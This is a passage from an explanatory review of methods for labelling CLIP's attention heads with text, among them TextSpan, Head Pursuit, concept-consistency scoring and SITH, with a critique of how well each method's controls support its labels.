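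CLIP can mistake a cat for a goose if someone writes "Goose" across the photograph. TextSpan had already found heads whose text descriptions were about letters of the alphabet, so these heads are plausible causes of the error. In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) start from the 2023 decomposition but replace its text labels with learned features. They train a transcoder that predicts an attention block's output from the outputs of its heads. Each head has its own encoder, so every feature belongs to one head.

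The researchers then use two scores to identify the heads that respond to writing. For the first, they add text to unlabelled images and calculate how strongly attention to the text patches supports each feature, compared with attention to other patches. The second is the average CLIP similarity among the images that activate a feature. Images that have only writing in common tend to look different, so a low score suggests a text feature. In late layers, the two scores largely identify the same heads.

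In the heads selected by the first score, Liu and colleagues shifted the class token's attention away from the image patches. Averaged over five CLIP models, accuracy rose from 55.1% to 70.8% on one set of photographs with misleading words and from 45.6% to 75.8% on another. On ordinary images it fell from 81.5% to 81.1%. Dyslexify, an earlier defence that needs labelled images, reached 68.5% and 70.7% in its developers' tests with more data.

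This supports the idea that some heads specialise, at least in written text, but it is not evidence for TextSpan's labels because neither score uses a text description.

### Head Pursuit and the unembedding matrix

TextSpan needs a text encoder that shares a space with the component under study. A model that generates text has something similar in its unembedding matrix, which contains one vector for each word or word piece in its vocabulary. At each step, the model multiplies the final state of the residual stream by this matrix. The larger the inner product between that state and a word's vector, the more likely the model is to produce the word. Attention heads add their outputs to the same residual stream, so a researcher can compare those outputs with the word vectors without learning a map into CLIP's space.

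*Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) used the unembedding matrix as a dictionary for labelling heads. It studied the language model Mistral-7B and several vision-language models, including LLaVA, which passes image patches from a vision encoder to a language model. It analysed the heads of the language model, not those of the vision encoder.

The algorithm, simultaneous orthogonal matching pursuit, works as follows:

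1. Run many examples through the model, average each head's output over the tokens of an example, and stack the results as the rows of a matrix.
2. For every word vector, take the inner product with each row and add up the absolute values. Choose the word with the largest total.
3. Find the weights with which all the words chosen so far best reconstruct the rows, in the least-squares sense.
4. Subtract the reconstruction and return to step 2, typically for 50 rounds.

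TextSpan removes the chosen directions by projection, which leaves the same remainder as the least-squares fit, but the selection rules differ. TextSpan chooses the candidate with the largest variance, so it ignores anything a head adds equally to every example, whereas a rule that sums absolute values includes it.

The method also extends the logit lens, an older technique that compares a single internal vector with the unembedding matrix. Basile and colleagues point out that the logit lens amounts to one round of matching pursuit on one example. For one Mistral-7B head, their method returned "December", "July", "April", "October" and "February", while the most frequent logit-lens results included "Sunday" and "breakfast".

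Head Pursuit can also find heads related to a chosen concept. The user supplies a list of words, such as country names, and the algorithm uses only those words' vectors as the dictionary. It ranks the heads by how much of each head's variance the words explain. A person no longer has to read each head's list and decide what it is about, but someone still has to choose the words for the concept.

### Testing the selected heads

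To test a selection of heads, Basile and colleagues multiplied their outputs by −1 while the model ran. Later layers received the changed values, so the test included indirect effects. As a control, they did the same to ten random sets of other heads, matching the selection's number of heads in each layer.

On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, they selected heads for country names using the training questions and tested them on others. Inverting eight or more of Mistral-7B's heads (at least 0.8% of the total) clearly lowered the score on questions whose answer is a country. The score on other questions declined more slowly, and inverting random heads had no significant effect. Inverting heads chosen with the logit lens lowered both scores equally, so those heads mattered for answering questions but were not specific to countries.

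The effect was much stronger in captions that LLaVA wrote for photographs. The table shows the results of inverting 16 heads, as a share of the unaltered model's results. The caption score, CIDEr, measures agreement with human-written captions.

| Words counted | Selected heads | Logit-lens heads | Random heads (median) | Caption score, selected heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 0.18 | 0.76 | 1.15 | 0.91 |
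| Sentiments | 0.10 | 1.23 | 1.32 | 0.98 |
| Quantities | 0.10 | 1.08 | 1.03 | 0.83 |

A caption about a dachshund in a pink sweater became one about a dachshund in a sweater. Multiplying 32 selected colour heads by 5 instead increased the number of colour words in captions to 2.44 times the original.

These controls are stronger than those in the 2023 Waterbirds test, where removing random heads also helped considerably. They show that the selected heads affect whether the model produces colour words, but not that the heads process colour in the image, because a head that only promotes colour words during text generation would give the same result.

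The selection was less effective for some image classification tasks. Inverting 16 selected heads reduced LLaVA's accuracy on handwritten digits to 28% of its normal level, while inverting random heads left it unchanged. On textures, inverting the selected heads reduced accuracy only to 94%, which Basile and colleagues suggest may reflect redundancy among heads. In Gemma3-12B, inverting 32 random heads cut accuracy on traffic signs to 41% of normal, although inverting the selected heads cut it to zero.

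Basile and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a linear structure that may not fully describe the heads, and that inverting or rescaling a whole head is a crude intervention. They also warn that an incomplete or noisy word list can select the wrong heads. In their own experiments, Gemma3 split some sentiment words into several pieces, and using the full list risked selecting heads that specialise in producing single letters, so they kept only the words it doesn't split.

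## Tests of whether the text labels describe what the heads do

A convincing list of TextSpan sentences can still describe a head badly in three ways, each of which needs its own test. The sentences may together account for most of the head's output even though none of them is right individually. They may each be right but have nothing in common, which makes a one-word name such as "colour" misleading. Or they may share a concept, but the model may not depend on that head for it.

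### Do the sentences cover a head's output?

If "red" is dropped from the candidate pool for the earlier invented head, with outputs (2,0), (−2,0), (0,1) and (0,−1), TextSpan picks "red stripes" first, because it explains 1.46 of the total variance of 2.5. Removing that direction leaves "striped" pointing along (−0.6, 0.8), which explains the remaining 1.04. The two labels still account for all the variance, as "red" and "striped" did. But a reader of the new list would call this a stripes head, although 80% of its variation is along "red".

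Long lists in ViT-L have the same weakness. Each head reduces its input to 64 numbers before writing to the residual stream, so its contributions lie in a subspace of about 64 dimensions within the 768-dimensional joint space. Since TextSpan projects the candidates into that subspace, sixty sentences with independent directions span nearly all of it, whatever they describe. This is an inference from the architecture, not a published finding, but it means the 72.77% accuracy with 60 descriptions per head is poor evidence for the labels. It may also explain why the larger ChatGPT pool lost its advantage at that length.

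People usually read only the first five sentences, which leave much of a head unexplained. *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the group behind Head Pursuit, measured how much of a head's variance lies along its first principal component, the direction that explains the most variance. In large vision transformers, the share is around 50% in early layers but only about 10% in late ones. No sentence can explain more variance than the first principal component, so five sentences can explain at most about half the variance of an average late head.

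The comparison with random vectors is more informative because Gandelsman and colleagues also ran it with short lists. Even with 10 descriptions per head, the ChatGPT sentences outperformed random directions that TextSpan chose by the same rule from an equally large pool.

The sentence vectors therefore lie closer to the directions that matter for classification than arbitrary directions do. The chosen sentences can still be wrong, because a misleading label can also beat chance. In the invented example, "red stripes" explains 1.46, while a random direction explains 1.25 on average. A stricter control would give each head the sentences that TextSpan chose for a different head.

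### Do a head's sentences share a concept?

In *Pruning the Paradox*, Avinash Madasu and two colleagues measured how well a head's sentences fit together. Their Concept Consistency Score works as follows:

1. TextSpan returns five sentences for each head in a CLIP model's last four layers.
2. ChatGPT, guided by five examples that the researchers labelled by hand, names the concept that best fits the five sentences.
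3. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet each judge whether each sentence matches that name.
4. The score is the number of sentences, from 0 to 5, that all three models accept.

One head that ChatGPT named "Animals" scored 5. Its sentences mention a donkey, a penguin and a prairie grouse, but they also include "Image with leopard print patterns". A head named "Professions" scored at most 1. Its sentences mention an animal trainer, Italian pizzerias, a motor race, street fashion and a leg.

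Across six CLIP models, between 16.7% and 32.8% of heads had a perfect score. The highest share, 21 of 64 heads, was in a ViT-L trained on the public LAION-2B dataset, the same kind of model that Gandelsman and colleagues labelled in 2023. Another 19 of its heads scored 4, and only three scored 0 or 1. Few heads in this model are therefore completely incoherent, but most have at least one sentence that doesn't fit.

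One of the researchers checked the judges by rating 100 descriptions from three models, but no independent reader did. The researcher's ratings agreed closely with the judges', with a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) of 0.81 to 0.83.

Some of the concept names are so broad that a perfect score means little. Of the ten top-scoring heads in OpenAI's ViT-B/16, ChatGPT named two "Visual" and others "Subjects", "Creative" and "Stylistic". Almost any description of a picture fits "Visual". The judges also see only the words and not the head's output, so they would readily accept "red stripes" and "striped" as describing a stripes head even if those labels were wrong.

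### Does removing a head remove the concept?

Madasu's team then switched heads off by setting their attention weights to zero. They compared how much accuracy fell when they removed consistent heads (score 5) with how much it fell when they removed inconsistent ones (score 0 or 1). CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small pictures in 10 and 100 classes.

| Model | CIFAR-100, intact | Consistent heads removed | Inconsistent heads removed | CIFAR-10, intact | Consistent heads removed | Inconsistent heads removed |
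|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, OpenAI | 65.08% | 56.07% | 62.39% | 75.68% | 71.31% | 73.61% |
| ViT-B/32, DataComp | 54.95% | 53.14% | 53.72% | 72.07% | 70.50% | 70.43% |
| ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 68.22% | 51.70% | 65.38% | 78.10% | 63.93% | 76.44% |
| ViT-B/16, LAION | 76.92% | 65.55% | 72.51% | 82.82% | 78.91% | 75.38% |
| ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 78.28% | 75.66% | 77.55% | 86.94% | 86.29% | 85.97% |
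| ViT-L/14, LAION | 83.37% | 80.07% | 83.25% | 88.29% | 86.48% | 88.19% |

On CIFAR-100, removing the consistent heads hurt performance more than removing the inconsistent ones in every model. On CIFAR-10, removing the inconsistent heads hurt more in three of the six models, but the difference was less than half a point in two of those. The third, ViT-B/16 trained on LAION data, lost 7.4 points without its inconsistent heads and 3.9 without its consistent ones.

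The two groups also differ in size. OpenAI's ViT-B/16 has ten consistent heads and four inconsistent ones, so removing the consistent group should do more damage anyway. A fairer control in the same paper removes the same number of randomly chosen heads from outside the consistent group, averaged over five draws. Removing the consistent heads still did more damage, though the gap was smaller in larger models. However, setting a head to zero also deletes its average output, which mean-ablation would keep, so part of the damage may come from shifting every image's representation by a constant.

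These results show that consistent heads matter for accuracy, but not that their labels are right. If the labels are right, removing a head should mainly hurt performance on tasks related to its label. Madasu's team tested this on Country-211, where the task is to name the country where a photograph was taken. Removing the location heads of ViT-B/16 lowered accuracy from 22.81% to 14.09%, while removing heads with unrelated labels had little effect, which is good evidence for the location labels.

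The evidence for object labels is much weaker. On CIFAR-10, removing the object heads of ViT-B/32 lowered accuracy from 87.6% to 86.02%, while removing location heads lowered it to 87.02% and removing colour heads to 87.22%. The paper's main results give lower accuracies for intact ViT-B/32 models on this dataset, 75.68% and 72.07%, without explaining the difference.

The team also argues that consistent heads drive social bias. They gave the models neutral prompts for 104 occupations and measured MaxSkew, which rises when the top-ranked photographs over-represent one group. On FairFace, a set of photographs of faces, removing the consistent heads of OpenAI's ViT-B/16 lowered the skew by race from 64.61 to 55.55 and by gender from 40.19 to 38.21. In OpenAI's ViT-L, the skew by race rose slightly, from 59.28 to 59.75, although the team describes the reduction as consistent across all models.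 The team reports no random-removal control for the bias results, so removing any ten heads might have had a similar effect.

Useful heads can also be found without labels. Basile and colleagues kept only the 5% of heads in a ViT-L version of CLIP whose outputs correlated best with the model's full output, and set everything else to zero, including the MLP blocks. Average accuracy over ten datasets was 71%, compared with 70% for the intact model and 33% for random heads. On handwritten digits, accuracy rose from 54% to 74%. An improvement after removing heads therefore supports a label only if using labels to choose which heads to remove works better than a label-free method.

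### Reading labels from the weights

Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, raise two objections to TextSpan. Its labels depend on the images used to collect the head outputs, and a description of a whole head is too coarse. Their alternative, SITH, which they presented at the CVPR 2026 conference, labels parts of a head using its weights:

1. Split the head's matrix W by singular value decomposition, a standard way of writing a matrix as a sum of simple parts. A ViT-L head has 64 parts, each with a reading direction uᵢ, a writing direction vᵢ and a strength σᵢ. For an input token x, the head computes W·x = Σᵢ σᵢ(uᵢ·x)vᵢ.
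2. Map each writing direction into CLIP's joint embedding space with the matrix P.
3. Approximate the result as a positive weighted sum of a few concepts, typically five, from ConceptNet, a database that supplies about 1.35 million candidates.

The last step uses COMP, another form of matching pursuit. In each round, COMP scores concepts by how well they match the part of the direction not yet explained, with a bonus for similarity to concepts already chosen.

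For head 8 of layer 23, the three strongest writing directions were red, purple and blue, whereas TextSpan would describe the whole head as dealing with colours. SITH also agrees with several of the 2023 labels. For head 7 of layer 22, TextSpan's list includes "Serene winter wonderland" and "Crisp autumn leaves", and SITH's strongest direction yields "late december" and "barren trees in winter". For head 4 of layer 20, TextSpan gives "Image with a pair of subjects" and SITH "two girls" and "comedy duos". This agreement is encouraging because the two methods start from different evidence, but both use CLIP's text encoder and these are selected examples.

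The similarity bonus makes SITH's labels look more coherent than the directions are. Without the bonus, the algorithm reconstructs the directions well but often selects unrelated concepts, much as the descriptions of CLIP's polysemantic neurons mix cars and boats. A coherent SITH list is therefore weak evidence that a direction has a single meaning. Some lists are odd even with the bonus. For example, one direction in a head for materials got the labels "comforting drink", "paramount titles" and "steel wines".

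Each label also covers only one end of an axis. If a token points away from uᵢ, the head writes the opposite of vᵢ, but COMP allows only positive coefficients and describes only vᵢ. The head's weights also show what it can write but not how often it does. Gentile and colleagues note that the actual contribution also depends on the input tokens and the attention weights.

### How SITH compares with TextSpan

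Gentile and colleagues repeated the Waterbirds test on ViT-L. They used GPT-5-mini to rate how closely the concepts for each of the 4,096 directions in the last four layers related to backgrounds or locations. They then set the strength of every direction rated 3 or more out of 5 to zero.

| Intervention | Overall accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.5% | 47.9% |
| Random directions removed (average of five runs) | 72.0% | 45.1% |
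| TextSpan's location heads removed | 81.8% | 68.0% |
| SITH's background directions removed | 82.7% | 70.6% |

SITH's lead over TextSpan is only 2.6 points in one model, and Gentile and colleagues report no error bars for it. The comparison with random removal is more important. Removing random directions lowered worst-group accuracy slightly on average over five runs, whereas the best of five random removals in 2023 had raised it. An average is easier to beat than a best result, but SITH's lead of more than 25 points over random removal is strong evidence that the background labels pick out relevant directions.

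Labels for unsafe content were much less useful. The researchers suppressed or reversed directions with labels related to topics such as violence and nudity, then tested whether unsafe queries retrieved safe material. The share of queries with the right safe result in the top ten rose from 29.3% to 29.5% for text queries and from 38.9% to 40.4% for image queries. Safe-CLIP, a model trained for this purpose, reached 46.3% and 62.3%. The labels may have missed the relevant directions, or much of the unsafe content may reach the output through other components.

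Fine-tuning CLIP on a known topic makes it possible to check the labels against that topic. The researchers fine-tuned CLIP on flowers, pets or birds, then applied COMP to the change in each head's weights. For flowers, the strongest directions of change got labels such as "alpine flowers" and "camelia flower". A language model classified most of the directions as relevant to the training topic on all three datasets. This supports the labels at the level of broad topics, but not of individual words.

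Gentile and colleagues also retrieved the images closest to each direction and had a vision-language model rate how well the images matched the label. SITH scored higher than TextSpan, even when TextSpan used the ConceptNet pool. But Gentile and colleagues ranked the images by the whole representation at that layer, not by the head's own output. A good match therefore shows that the label suits the direction, but the head may rarely write in that direction. It may also be easier to match images to a narrow label than to a description of a whole head.

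### Dependence on the images

TextSpan ranks sentences by variance, so the choice of images matters. If all the pictures are grey, there is little colour variation for a colour head's labels to describe. Basile and colleagues provide some evidence on how much this matters by comparing each head's principal components on ImageNet with those on 13 other datasets, including satellite photographs, handwritten digits and random pixels. They matched each component with its closest counterpart from the other dataset, gave stronger components more weight, and combined the similarities into a score from 0 to 1.

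In early layers, heads had almost the same components on every dataset. Similarity fell with depth, and in the last layers only a few heads per dataset stood out. TextSpan labels those last layers, so the result is only a partial answer to the objection. The head for shades of grey, head 11 of layer 22, had very different components on ImageNet and on a set of black-and-white sketches. Basile and colleagues print text descriptions for only three heads in this comparison, which is too few to tell how often a different dataset would change a label.

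SITH avoids most of this dependence because it needs no head outputs. It still uses an average image vector, computed from the image collection CC12M, to correct for an offset between CLIP's image and text vectors. It also needs CLIP's text encoder, so it cannot label a model such as DINO without a learned map into CLIP's space.

### Dependence on the candidate pool

Each method here can only choose labels from its pool of text. Gentile and colleagues compared four pools, from TextSpan's 3,498 sentences to ConceptNet. ConceptNet gave the most accurate reconstructions with every selection algorithm and list length they tried. A larger pool has an advantage in this test because it offers more directions to choose from, but it can also add concepts that a smaller one lacks. For example, TextSpan's pool contains no unsafe concepts, so no label from it could correctly describe a direction for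 violence.

*Domain Adaptation of Attention Heads for Zero-shot Anomaly Detection* (2025) shows how hard it can be to separate the influence of the pool of candidate labels from that of the head. Jeong, Heo and colleagues gave each head in CLIP a trainable weight, trained the weights to find defects in photographs of products, and then used TextSpan to label the heads. The heads that training had strengthened had labels about colour, texture, spatial structure and size, all plausible signs of a defect. Heads whose weight stayed the same or fell had labels such as "scotland", "nokia", "ebay" and "whether".

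The training did not use the labels, so the pattern is some evidence that they carry information. Jeong and colleagues attribute the odd words to noise that CLIP picked up from web data. But "ebay" and "whether" look like entries from a list of common web words, and they could not have come from a pool of image descriptions. The apparent noise may therefore come from the pool of candidate labels rather than from the heads.

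### The offset between image and text vectors

CLIP's image vectors and text vectors occupy separate regions of the joint space, a separation called the modality gap. All text vectors share a large component, and so do all image vectors. This can distort the results of any method that compares the two directly.

TextSpan's variance rule cancels one side of the offset. Write a sentence's vector as μ + s, where μ is the average text vector and s is the part specific to that sentence. Write the head's output for image k as a + dₖ, where a is its average over all images. The inner product is then

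(μ + s)·(a + dₖ) = (μ + s)·a + μ·dₖ + s·dₖ

The first term is the same for every image, so the head's average output doesn't affect the variance. The term μ·dₖ remains, so if a head's output varies along the average text direction, every sentence gets credit for that variation, whatever its meaning.

Suppose the common part has length 0.9 and each sentence's own part has length 0.4, at right angles to it. A head's output has variance 1 along the specific part of "red" and, independently, variance 1 along the common part. "Red" then scores 0.4² + 0.9² = 0.97, and a sentence unrelated to anything the head does still scores 0.9² = 0.81. Without the common part, the scores would be 0.16 and 0. "Red" scores higher in both cases, but the common part makes the two scores proportionally much closer, so a small accidental correlation could put the wrong sentence first. Removing the first chosen direction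 also removes most of the common part, so later choices should be less affected.

SITH subtracts the average text vector from every concept and the average image vector from every writing direction before comparing them. Gentile and colleagues do not describe applying this correction to TextSpan in their comparison, so some of SITH's advantage in matching labels to images may come from the correction rather than from its finer division of the heads.
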